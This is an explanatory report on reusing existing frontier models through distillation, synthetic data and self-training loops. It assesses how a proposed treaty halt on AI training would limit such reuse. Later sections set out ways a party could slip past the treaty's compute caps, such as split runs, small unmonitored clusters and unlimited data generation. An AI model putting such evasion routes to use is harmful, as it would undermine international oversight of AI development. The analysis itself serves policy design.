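| Teacher | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | – | – |
| Student A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Student B | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.69 | 1.20 |

The ordinary loss is the same for both students because both give "mat" a probability of 0.5. The distillation loss is higher for student B, which gives "moon" a higher probability than "floor". A student that copied the teacher exactly would have a distillation loss of 0.90, the lowest possible here.

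The two losses also push student B in different directions. Each training step changes the student's score for a token in proportion to the target probability minus the student's probability. With the ordinary loss, this difference is +0.5 for "mat", −0.1 for "floor" and −0.4 for "moon", so "floor" becomes less likely even though it is a sensible continuation. With the distillation loss, the differences are +0.1, +0.2 and −0.3.

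Matching the teacher's full probabilities requires its weights or an owner willing to share those probabilities. Many companies that sell access to a model don't provide them, as *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) points out. Their customers can train a student only on text that the teacher writes. Each token is a single draw from the teacher's probabilities, so the student needs many examples to learn what one full set of probabilities would have shown.

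In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answer and the teacher grades each token. *Beyond the Best Teacher* (2026) uses the penalty ln(q/p), where q is the student's probability for the token and p is the teacher's. If student B writes "moon", the penalty is ln(0.4/0.1) = 1.39. If it writes "floor", the penalty is −1.10, which amounts to a reward. The student gets feedback on the text it produces, including its mistakes. This method also needs the teacher's probabilities, though someone without access to them can get a cruder version by asking the teacher for a written grade.

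An owner of the weights can use all of these methods, and can also run the teacher once and save its probabilities. The teacher then does not have to run while the student trains, as *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) explains. Saving only the 15 most likely tokens at each position, at six bytes each, would take about 90 terabytes for a trillion tokens of text, but saving too few tokens per position can make the student worse.

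### When distillation beats ordinary training

In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, a team at Apple measured how much a teacher helps a student, using models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. One set of experiments used six teachers and varied the size and training length of their students. Another fixed the students and varied the teachers. A third combined ten teachers with students of five sizes. The students' loss used only the teacher's probabilities, not the actual next token.

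A teacher's size and training length turned out to matter only through its own loss. A small teacher trained for a long time was as useful as a large one trained briefly, provided the two predicted text equally well. The team fitted this law:

L_S = L_T + M × (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ

M = L_T^(−c₀) × (1 + (L_T / (d₁ × L₀))^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁)

L_S is the student's loss and L_T is the teacher's. N is the number of parameters in the student, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. L₀ is the loss the student would have reached by ordinary training on the same number of tokens. The other letters are fitted positive constants.

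In words, the student's loss is the teacher's loss plus a penalty for imperfect imitation. The penalty shrinks as the student gets larger or trains for longer. It grows as the teacher gets better, because a better teacher is harder to imitate. Improving the teacher lowers the teacher's loss but raises the penalty, and beyond some point the student gets worse. Researchers call this the capacity gap. The law's predictions were within about 1 percent of the measured losses.

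The cost of distillation has three parts:

compute ≈ 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

The first term covers training the student, the second covers running the teacher on the student's data, and the third covers training the teacher. N_S and N_T are the parameter counts of the student and the teacher, and D_S and D_T are the numbers of tokens each trains on.

If a developer has to train a teacher first and wants only one student, ordinary training always gives the student a lower loss for the same total compute. The Apple team remarks that the opposite result would have been strange, since it would mean that learning from a model of the data beats learning from the data itself. If the teacher already exists, distillation is better up to an amount of compute that rises with the student's size. Beyond that amount, ordinary training catches up, because the student has seen enough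 real text to learn whatever a network of its size can learn, and imitating an imperfect teacher only makes it worse.

Distillation suits a party that comes out of a halt with a kept model, because its teacher is already trained. A party that had destroyed its models would first have to train a teacher, so it should train the new model directly instead.

Running the teacher still takes compute, and the added share depends on the relative size of the two models. If DeepSeek had used V3.2, with 37 billion active parameters, to teach V4-Flash, with 13 billion, throughout pretraining, running the teacher would have nearly doubled the compute. For a successor with ten times the teacher's active parameters, it would add only about 3 percent.

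Nobody knows how much compute ordinary training would need to catch up with distillation for a frontier model. The Apple law comes from models far smaller than any that a halt would aim to prevent, and it covers only the loss on one kind of English text.

### How developers use teachers

Google used this loss to train smaller open models from a larger one, according to *Gemma 2* (2024), and also used distillation for Gemini 1.5.

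Meta distilled Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, from a teacher called Behemoth. According to Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Maverick has 17 billion active parameters and Behemoth has 288 billion, and Behemoth was still in training at the time. Meta trained Maverick on both the teacher's probabilities and the actual next tokens, and changed the balance between them during training.

Processing one token with Behemoth takes more than five times as much compute as training Maverick on it. Meta avoided most of this extra compute by collecting the teacher's outputs during Behemoth's own pretraining, when Behemoth had to process the text anyway, and ran Behemoth separately only on new data. The owner of a kept teacher is no longer pretraining it, so unless the owner saved the outputs, it would have to run the teacher separately on all the distillation data.

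By 2026, several developers were also using distillation late in post-training to combine specialist models into one. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), DeepSeek-V4 learned from more than ten teachers by matching their probabilities over the full vocabulary. Xiaomi trained MiMo-V2-Flash using both token-by-token grades from specialist teachers and rewards for correct results.

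For subjects that no specialist teacher covered, NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra to learn from one of its own earlier checkpoints, according to *Branch and Consolidate* (2026). Learning from new teachers can erode what a model already knows, and the old checkpoint serves to limit that loss, much as replayed text does in continued pretraining. An owner could therefore continue training one copy of a kept model and use another copy as a teacher to limit forgetting.

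### Can a student surpass its teacher?

Some of the students in the Apple experiments reached a lower loss than the teacher that supplied all their targets, which researchers call weak-to-strong generalization. A frozen frontier model may therefore be useful for more than making copies. The margin was probably small, since the fitted law always predicts a higher loss for the student than for the teacher and still matches the data to within about 1 percent.

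Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, tested weaker teachers more directly. They trained a student with 1.7 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, using each of 24 teachers in turn. The teachers had 0.7 to 8 billion parameters and had trained on 10 to 300 billion tokens. The loss combined real text with the teacher's probabilities:

loss = (1 − α) × ordinary loss + α × distillation loss

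For each teacher, they tried values of α from 0.2 to 1 and kept the best one for each measure. The table shows how much the student improved, in percent, over the same student trained without a teacher.

| Teacher | Teacher's training compute relative to the student's | Fit to the training text | Fit to other text | Benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion parameters, 10 billion tokens | 0.08 | −2.9 | −3.2 | −0.5 |
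| 1.7 billion, 10 billion | 0.2 | −1.4 | −1.1 | −0.4 |
| 0.7 billion, 30 billion | 0.25 | −1.2 | −0.5 | +1.3 |
| 1.7 billion, 30 billion | 0.6 | +0.5 | +1.5 | +1.4 |
| 1.7 billion, 50 billion | 1 | +1.0 | +3.5 | +1.5 |
| 1.7 billion, 300 billion | 6 | +3.3 | +7.6 | +4.3 |
| 8 billion, 300 billion | 28 | +4.0 | +7.2 | +2.8 |

A somewhat weaker teacher did help. Lu and Liu highlight the third row, in which a smaller teacher with less training raised the student's benchmark accuracy by 1.3 percent. But the same teacher made the student slightly worse at predicting text, so this row alone is weak evidence. The fourth row is more convincing because all three measures improved.

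The gains from weak teachers may not justify the compute needed to run them. The teacher in the fifth row, identical to the student except for its random seed, improved the student about as much as 9 to 24 percent more tokens would have, judging by how much a model of this size improved between 50 and 80 billion tokens. Running that teacher adds a third to the student's training compute. For the same extra compute, the same-size teacher trained on 300 billion tokens helped about as much as 30 to 60 percent more tokens would have. A party with plenty of chips but little text might accept either.

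The first two rows matter most for going beyond a frozen frontier. Teachers with a fifth or less of the student's training compute made the student worse on every measure, even at the lowest weight tested. If the same proportions held at the frontier, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would be a poor pretraining teacher for a successor trained with 10^27. The developer could perhaps use it only early in the run, before the student overtakes it. The models tested were small, so the threshold at which a teacher starts to hurt the student could be different for large ones.

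A student can also learn from several teachers with different strengths. *Beyond the Best Teacher* describes a method that discards problems no teacher can solve reliably and, for each remaining problem, gives more weight to the teachers that do well on it. A student that learned each teacher's strengths could outperform any one of them. Someone with several kept models, each strong in a different field, could use this method to build a better all-round model, but it wouldn't train the new model on problems that none of them can solve reliably.

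Reinforcement learning has no such ceiling, because the reward comes from checking the answer. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that the large gains in reasoning now come from reinforcement learning. On this view, a teacher's examples mainly get the student to the point where some of its attempts succeed, and even that step is optional, since DeepSeek successfully trained R1-Zero from a base model without such examples, though less efficiently.

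A kept teacher can bring a new model up to about the teacher's own level with less compute. Improving much beyond that level takes new data, more training or reinforcement learning, and the teacher supplies little of those.

### The disputes of 2026

In 2026, Anthropic accused several Chinese companies of training their models on Claude's outputs without permission. It published figures in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* in February and in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* in September.

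| Company | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Zhipu | – | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000 in 20 days |

In June, Anthropic had told US senators that Alibaba's total was nearly 29 million between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). That period overlaps with the September report's, so the two counts can't simply be added.

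Anthropic claims that distillation lets a competitor acquire capabilities in a fraction of the time and cost of developing them. It says its own experiments found significant gains in coding, agentic work and reasoning from fewer exchanges than these companies had collected, but it doesn't quantify them. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI describe distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy and credit it with much shorter development times.

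Of the accused companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared, and Alibaba had not replied to a request for comment from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). The newspaper quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, which Anthropic's September report also accuses. Tian said that distillation is common throughout the industry and that the accusations were meant to hold China back. When US officials made similar claims about Moonshot's Kimi K3, researchers replied that there was no evidence for them and pointed to the model's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

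Some of the most detailed doubts come from Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert estimates that the exchanges alleged in February totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each. That is enough to improve post-training noticeably, since Olmo 3's fine-tuning data was about 20 billion tokens. But nearly all of those tokens were MiniMax's and Moonshot's, and Lambert considers DeepSeek's share negligible.

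The September figures weaken the argument that the numbers were small. On the same assumption, Alibaba's exchanges alone would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. But the count doesn't show how much of this text went into training. Zhipu, for example, used most of its exchanges to clean data it had already collected.

Lambert also argues, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, that a teacher's answers, whatever their volume, are the start of a long process. The developer still has to generate and filter more data, then run reinforcement learning on the student's own attempts, and this later work now accounts for more of the final performance than it used to. The strongest model is also often not the best teacher, which fits the capacity gap that Apple measured.

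Others think distillation has a real effect but could be replaced. The Zyphra researcher argues that Chinese companies could pay human experts for similar data, as American ones do, but use models because they are far cheaper. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access to the models would be a temporary setback and would hurt the independent laboratories most. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, think the effect is plausibly significant and ask how large the gap between the two countries would be if American companies slowed down. During a pause, the leading models would still be available as teachers while others caught up.

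Nobody has published a comparison of the same model trained by one company with and without the teacher's outputs, so the dispute doesn't show what percentage those outputs save. It does show that companies found a stronger model's text worth collecting on a huge scale.

The owner of a kept model would have a better source than these companies did. It could use the model's full token probabilities and unabridged reasoning, whereas Claude now shows its users only summaries of its reasoning. Generating 400 billion tokens with a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take only about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, or 1 percent of the compute used to pretrain V3, although chips run less efficiently when generating text. But the accused companies were learning from a model better than their own. A party whose kept model is already its best can use it to rebuild that level of ability in a new design, while a party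 that had fallen behind and then obtained someone else's frontier checkpoint would have more to learn from it.

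## Synthetic data written by kept models

A kept model can also write text for its successor to train on. This requires less access to the kept model than training the successor to match its output probabilities. A successor of any design can train on the text, and a developer can generate it once, store it and use it in many runs. A frontier checkpoint adds little for some kinds of text, such as rewritten web pages, which models with 1 to 8 billion parameters produce about as usefully as much larger ones. Correct solutions to hard problems, however, have to come from a strong model.

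### The main kinds of synthetic data

The simplest kind of synthetic data is rewritten web text. *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a German-language model, reports that Qwen3-8B rewrote 84 billion tokens of low-quality web text in the style of textbooks, children's textbooks or blogs. Models trained only on the rewrites did about as well as models trained on web text that was higher quality to begin with.

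A model can also write new material. To train phi-1.5, an early Microsoft model, the developers chose 20,000 topics and generated about 20 billion tokens of textbook-like text, according to *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023). The only training data not written by a model was 6 billion tokens of code.

A model that gets the same request many times tends to write similar texts. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a paper on a family of open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes one way to make the texts more varied. Each request combined one of 1,304 standard algorithms, a snippet of real code, and random settings such as difficulty and subject. The open model GPT-OSS-120B wrote 259 million programming tasks from these requests.

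Old models can also select training data. For Microsoft's Phi-4, language models labeled about a million examples of web text, and the team trained small, fast classifiers on the labels to pick the best pages from bulk web archives.

In rejection sampling, the model writes several solutions to a problem, a check removes the wrong ones, and the developer trains on the rest. The improved model can then write the next batch.

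### Phi-4 and its teacher

Phi-4, released in December 2024, has 14 billion parameters and trained on about 10 trillion tokens. Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024) report in *Phi-4 Technical Report* that 40 percent of these were synthetic and another 15 percent were rewritten web pages. Each group contained only about 290 billion distinct tokens, so training went through the synthetic text nearly 14 times and the rewrites about five times.

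Abdin and colleagues describe GPT-4o as Phi-4's teacher. The student did better on science and mathematics but far worse on facts:

| Test | Phi-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 56.1 | 50.6 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 80.4 | 74.6 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 84.8 | 88.1 |
| SimpleQA (factual recall) | 3.0 | 39.4 |

Memorized test answers probably don't explain the lead in mathematics, because Phi-4 also beat much larger models on a competition held after the team had collected its data. A likelier reason is that the team took majority votes over several answers, ran generated code against tests, and used tens of millions of problems from existing sources, rather than only copying GPT-4o's answers. Post-training contributed too, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of synthetic pretraining data.

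The team also trained a 13-billion-parameter model without any ordinary web text. It scored 12.1 points higher than its predecessor, phi-3-medium, on a programming test but 14.8 points lower on trivia. When rewritten web pages made up half the data, the trivia deficit shrank to 7.7 points. Anyone who kept a model but lost its original training text could therefore expect a successor with good reasoning and patchy knowledge.

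### How much training mixed data saves

In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) measured how much synthetic data speeds up training. They trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens, using different mixtures of web pages and text written by a 7-billion-parameter model. At the larger data budgets, training on one-third web pages rewritten by that model and two-thirds original pages reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than training on originals alone. Rewritten pages alone gave no speedup, and textbook-style text alone gave notably higher loss.

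A speedup of 5 to 10 times would save 80 to 90 percent of the training compute, before counting the compute used to write the synthetic data. If a 7-billion-parameter model writes a third of the tokens for a 1-billion-parameter student, and the student sees each token once, the writing adds 78 percent to the student's training compute. The saving then falls to between 64 and 82 percent. For a student with 37 billion active parameters, the writing would add only 2 percent.

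A frontier developer should expect a much smaller speedup, however, because the web pages in the comparison were unfiltered. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens each and averaged their scores on 12 benchmarks. Models trained on low-rated web pages scored 8.8, those trained on high-rated pages from the same collection scored 11.8, and those trained on DCLM, a well-curated collection, scored 13.8. The best mixture of web pages and synthetic text scored 17.2. Synthetic text therefore still helped, but filtering alone could probably have produced part of the speedup that Kang and colleagues found.

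Synthetic text looked less favorable when Kang and colleagues extrapolated to larger models than when they extrapolated to larger data budgets. The K2-Horizon team found something similar when it compared three data mixtures. The team predicted that the best mixture for a 1.5-billion-parameter model would be the worst at 32 billion, because small models learn quickly from mathematics and instruction-style data while larger ones gain more from web text. It chose a mixture with more web text but still used about 10 trillion synthetic tokens, for models trained on up to 22 trillion tokens each.

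The best proportion of synthetic text is unsettled. Kang and colleagues put it at about 30 percent, while Niklaus and colleagues got their best results with 60 to 80 percent. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because the first study measured loss, the second measured benchmark scores, and they started from different web text.

The two studies mostly agree that a larger writer is no better. In the first, a 70-billion-parameter writer did no better than an 8-billion-parameter one. In the second, a 27-billion-parameter writer gave 14.8 and a 1-billion-parameter writer gave 15.3. Variety seems to matter more than following instructions carefully. The small model SmolLM2 wrote complete solutions in only 68 percent of a sample of mathematics rewrites, compared with 100 percent for Qwen 3, yet SmolLM2's text trained better students. Qwen 3 began 115 of its 1,000 samples with identical text.

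Small models that can rewrite web pages are already public, so destroying frontier checkpoints would do little to prevent this use of synthetic data.

### The compute needed to write the text

Writing a token takes about 2 × active parameters in FLOP. For a kept model with 37 billion active parameters, like DeepSeek-V3, a trillion tokens take

2 × 37 billion × 1 trillion = 7.4 × 10^22 FLOP

Training a model of the same size on those tokens once takes three times as much, or 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

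Reusing synthetic text during pretraining further lowers the ratio of generation compute to training compute. A model of this size could have generated all 580 billion distinct tokens of Phi-4's synthetic text and web rewrites with about 5 percent of Phi-4's pretraining compute. For K2-Horizon, Qwen3-32B generated 800 billion tokens of mathematics solutions using about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, or 2.4 percent of the pretraining compute of the largest model in the family.

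Generating text takes more chip time than these figures suggest, because chips run less efficiently at it than at training. The first two rows below come from a comparison by Niklaus and colleagues, and the third follows from DeepSeek's figures for the samples it produced while training R1.

| Data set | Writer | Tokens | Chip-hours | Tokens per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinePhrase | SmolLM2, 1.7 billion parameters | 486 billion | 14,700 (H100) | 33 million |
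| REWIRE | Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 400 billion | 352,000 (H100) | 1.1 million |
| R1's samples | Mostly an early R1, 37 billion active parameters | 4.3 billion | 5,000 (H800) | 0.9 million |

R1's rate counts only the tokens DeepSeek kept, and the team threw away every wrong solution.

By the rule above, the chips in the first two rows ran at about 3 to 5 percent of their peak, not counting the reading of source pages. The chips that trained DeepSeek-V3 ran at about a third of theirs. At 4 percent, generating a trillion tokens with a model that has 37 billion active parameters would take about 520,000 H100-hours, nearly three times as many as training a model of the same size on those tokens. Better generation software could narrow this gap.

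Generating synthetic data uses compute for running a model rather than training one, so a cap on training compute may not cover it. A party that could still run its models during a halt could have the data ready before a breakout began.

### R1's samples

DeepSeek collected 804,745 samples, averaging 5,355 tokens each, while making R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), an intermediate version of the model wrote several solutions to each reasoning problem, and the team kept only the correct ones. A program checked some answers, and V3 compared others with a reference answer. About 600,000 samples came from this process, mostly in mathematics and programming. The rest covered tasks such as writing and factual questions, and some of these came from V3's older fine-tuning data.

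The team fine-tuned six smaller Qwen and Llama models on the samples. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model then scored 72.6 percent on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, compared with R1's 79.8 percent. The same base model reached only 47.0 percent after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, in which it wrote over 5 million answers of its own. Because both versions started from the same base, the comparison is unusually clean evidence of how much training on a stronger model's text helps.

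DeepSeek also used the samples to build R1 itself, going back to V3's base model and fine-tuning it on them. The resulting model scored 33.2 percent on hard programming problems, compared with 30.4 percent for the intermediate version that had written the solutions. The two scored about the same on medium problems. Another round of reinforcement learning raised the score on hard problems to 34.4 percent.

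### How far a loop can go

A model can learn from its own answers because checking them adds information. Without the check, training would mostly teach the model to repeat its mistakes. Reinforcement learning repeats the cycle of writing, checking and training thousands of times. R1-Zero, the precursor to R1, improved from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on AIME 2024 with rewards only for correct answers and the required format.

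*A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) explains why the gains from such loops speed up and then level off. A better model produces more answers that pass the check, which gives it more data for the next round. Under some conditions, starting with easy problems and moving to harder ones works better than a fixed mixture.

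Researchers disagree about whether a loop creates new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in K independent attempts is

pass@K = 1 − (1 − p)^K

A model with a 5 percent chance of solving a problem in one attempt has a 96 percent chance of solving it at least once in 64 independent attempts. Training could raise its success in one attempt to 60 percent without making any new problem solvable. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) reports this pattern in a small programming language for transforming text, where an exact interpreter checked every answer. The trained model did better with few attempts, but the original model overtook it in every run when both had enough attempts. The experiment covers one narrow domain, so it doesn't establish a limit for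 large models trained on many kinds of problems. Even if such a limit exists, turning one success in twenty into a reliable skill is a large gain for anyone who wants a usable system.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) surveys self-improvement loops from early methods such as STaR onward and concludes that they don't stabilize on their own, even where answers are easy to verify.

Open-ended writing has no comparable check. Another model can grade an essay, but training then rewards whatever that grader scores highly. DeepSeek saw the reward from its helpfulness grader rise while programming performance fell, and used such rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps of R1's final reinforcement learning. A model that grades its own writing may amplify its own biases, as *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns. In open-ended writing, a kept model mostly restates information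 it already has. It can put a fact in a form that is easier to learn from, but it can't supply facts missing from both its weights and its source documents.

### Model collapse

Shumailov and colleagues raised the best-known objection to synthetic data, model collapse, in 2024. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes their finding that if each generation of models trains on text from the last, rare content gradually disappears and the output becomes repetitive.

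Suppose a dialect word appears in one document out of a thousand, and a model that has learned this rate perfectly writes a thousand documents. The chance that none of them contains the word is 0.999^1000, or about 37 percent. If none does, a successor trained only on those documents would never learn the word, and neither would any later generation.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year that models do not collapse if developers keep the real data and add synthetic text to it. The word then stays in the training data whatever the model writes. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) cites a 2024 result that errors can stay bounded under these conditions.

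Results on model collapse can seem to contradict each other. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is inevitable in a simple statistical model when synthetic data replaces all real data in every generation, but finds that keeping even 1 percent real data changes this outcome. Kang and colleagues cite experiments in which 1 percent synthetic data caused collapse in a small model.

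Part of the disagreement is about what "collapse" means. *Context Collapse* (2026) lists several definitions in use, including any increase in error compared with real data, the loss of rare cases, and the appearance of invented ones. A slightly worse model has collapsed by the first definition but may still be usable.

Kang and colleagues found no degradation after one round of training on rewritten web pages, but mixtures with textbook-style text did show patterns that collapse theory predicts, especially with little data. They did not test repeated rounds. Two other worries remain as of 2026. *Position* (2026) argues that languages with little text would suffer first, since generated text can easily outnumber the real examples. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* broke results down by skill and found that repeated training strengthened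 what a model was already good at and weakened the rest.

A party coming out of a halt would probably need only one or two rounds, so collapse should be a minor problem if the party still has its original text. Without that text the risk is greater, though even a small amount of real text may help a lot. *It's All Training* (2026) presents SYNTH, a wholly synthetic collection built from 50,000 Wikipedia articles, and reports that a 600-million-parameter model trained on it beat the same model trained on web data by more than ten points. But in tests by Niklaus and colleagues, SYNTH scored 10.0, well below DCLM's 13.8. SYNTH includes material meant to replace post-training, which may explain its better result in its developers' comparison.

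### The work a kept model replaces

A kept model can do much of the work of collecting, cleaning and labeling data. The K2-Horizon team had no large set of programming problems, so it generated one. Rewriting weak German pages gave developers useful text that they would otherwise have had to find elsewhere. Language models rated web pages instead of people, and V3 graded answers that a simple program could not.

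People still had to find good source material and design the requests. Abdin and colleagues found that small errors in the source text could badly damage the synthetic text built on it, and they wrote separate software to extract clean text from each type of source. They also found that their models learned substantially more from real questions than from synthetic ones.

Inspecting the data also matters. The K2-Horizon team looked at the problems with the longest solutions, expecting them to be the hardest, and found that most involved testing whether a large number was prime or finding its prime factors. These problems made up 4 percent of the collection but accounted for 59 percent of the Qwen3 solutions that the team had to discard for running too long.

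## Two proposals for kept models: limit further training or destroy the weights

A treaty that halts frontier training has to settle what happens to existing models, since they can be used as starting weights, as teacher models, or to generate training data. The most detailed draft treaty would let people keep using them but limit further training. A proposal from September 2026 would destroy the weights of the strongest models.

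### Use allowed, large changes forbidden

Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published their draft treaty in November 2025. It defines a training run as any computation that optimizes a model's parameters, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its definition of "post-training" covers the usual sense, training that follows a model's pretraining, but also any training of a model that existed before the treaty took effect. Training an old base model on another trillion tokens of web text, which engineers would call continued pretraining, would therefore count as post-training under the treaty.

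| Size of the run | Pretraining a new model | Any further training of an old model |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | Free | Free |
| 10^22 to 10^23 | Needs approval | Needs approval |
| 10^23 to 10^24 | Needs approval | Banned |
| Above 10^24 | Banned | Banned |

Before a run that needs approval, the developer must submit its code, data and compute estimate. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree in writing, and the run may use only techniques on an approved list. A technical body set up by the treaty can ask for checkpoints and pause the run.

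The proposal to limit further training treats the use of old models as impossible to prevent. By its count, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP as of mid-2025, and the weights of many of these will have become public. Large changes to the models are easier to prevent because they take many chips, which inspectors can watch. Inspectors could also limit the speed of the connections between chips. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does, so slower connections would prevent training while still letting people run models.

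MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* calls the 10^24 FLOP limit a gamble that nobody could train a superintelligence with that much compute and pre-treaty methods. That gamble applies to models trained from scratch. A checkpoint that took 10^26 FLOP to train is already a hundred times over the limit, and a permitted run of further training would add 0.1% to its compute. For old models, the gamble is instead that a small amount of further training can't make a frontier model much more dangerous. MIRI acknowledges that the effect of post-training compute on ability is less well understood than that of pretraining compute.

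Other proposals hardly address kept models. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. Four cap training compute, at levels between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP, but only the MIRI draft gives a number for post-training. One of the others would require a license for any change that makes a model more capable, whatever its size.

### What fits under the limit

For a model with 37 billion active parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3, the limit works out to

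10^23 / (6 × 37 billion) ≈ 450 billion tokens

A model with ten times as many active parameters would get only 45 billion tokens of further training, so the limit is tightest for the largest models. MIRI estimates that a 10^24 FLOP run costs around a million dollars, which would make an old model's allowance worth about $100,000.

Several of the training runs already described can be measured against the limit:

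| Further training | Share of the 10^23 limit |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA's 300-billion-token continuation of a 15-billion-parameter model | 0.3 |
| Retraining Nemotron Nano 2 after pruning | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, from the V3 base | At most 1.7, probably under 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, from the V3 base | 1.9, or up to 5.5 counting attention |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, from V3.1 | 2.1 or more |
| Kimi K2.5, from the K2 base | 29 |

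The limit would have stopped Moonshot from building K2.5 in a single run and forced DeepSeek to halve its V3.1 extension. R1 might have been legal, because the figure of 1.7 assumes that the chips ran as efficiently as in V3's pretraining. They run less efficiently in reinforcement learning, so the true number of operations was probably below 10^23.

This is a serious weakness, because R1 had the largest effect on reasoning of any run in the table. It roughly doubled V3's score on a mathematics competition, whereas V3.2's extra pretraining was meant only to preserve ability. A limit on FLOP can therefore allow a large gain in ability while forbidding a small one. Reinforcement learning runs have since grown, and V3.2's post-training may have exceeded the limit, but a party could still repeat something like R1 and stay under it.

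Scher and colleagues worry that inventions that make much better use of fine-tuning could arrive with little warning. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues more broadly that a compute cap set below current practice still wouldn't pause progress, because data and algorithms would keep improving. The MIRI draft therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, and the head of its technical body could immediately change the limits for up to 30 days. But the list of approved techniques doesn't apply below 10^22 FLOP, so nobody would routinely check the methods used in small runs.

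### Repeated runs, teachers and generated data

Both of the draft's bans apply to each run separately, even when successive runs train the same weights. An owner could therefore in principle reach K2.5's total with thirty permitted runs, each starting from the previous run's checkpoint.

In practice the inspectors would have to approve each run, and either country could refuse. Scher and colleagues also restrict research on training methods "specifically optimized to evade" the thresholds, which might cover a split run. An owner who wanted to avoid inspectors would have to keep each run below 10^22 FLOP, on a cluster small enough to escape monitoring. The largest such cluster has the capacity of 16 H100 chips and would take about a week for each run of that size, or two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. It would also be short of memory, because the full training state of a model as large as V3 would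 take up about six times the memory of 16 H100s, going by the size of the Olmo-core checkpoint described earlier.

The drafters could close the gap by setting one limit on the total training done since the treaty took effect on a set of weights and any models derived from them.

Distillation is harder to classify. A student that starts from random weights is a new model, so its developer may use 10^24 FLOP, ten times the allowance for training the old model, even if the old model supplies every training target. It is also unclear whether running the teacher counts toward that limit. If it does, a student with 13 billion active parameters could learn from a V3-sized teacher on about 6.6 trillion tokens. If the owner had already saved the teacher's outputs and they didn't count, the student could train on almost 13 trillion.

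Using an old model to generate training data is not a training run, because it changes no parameters. The draft lists data generation among the "methods used to create frontier models", so a new method of generating data could fall under the research ban, and a monitored run could use only approved methods. But the draft sets no limit on how much text a model may generate. Slow connections between chips wouldn't prevent this either, since generating text is ordinary use.

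DeepSeek fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on R1's 800,000 samples, which took about 8 × 10^20 FLOP for each pass through the data. The resulting model scored far higher than the same Qwen model trained directly with reinforcement learning. Several passes would still fall below 10^22 FLOP, so a party could repeat this work without telling anyone. The draft thus limits the old weights most tightly but barely restricts the use of their output.

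### How existing laws count old compute

Existing laws also need a test for when a modified model becomes a new one, but they use it to assign paperwork and safety duties, not to ban training. The European Commission (2025) published guidelines on this for the EU's AI Act. According to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), any further training by the original developer is part of the same model's life cycle and never produces a new model. An outside company becomes the provider of a new model if its modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

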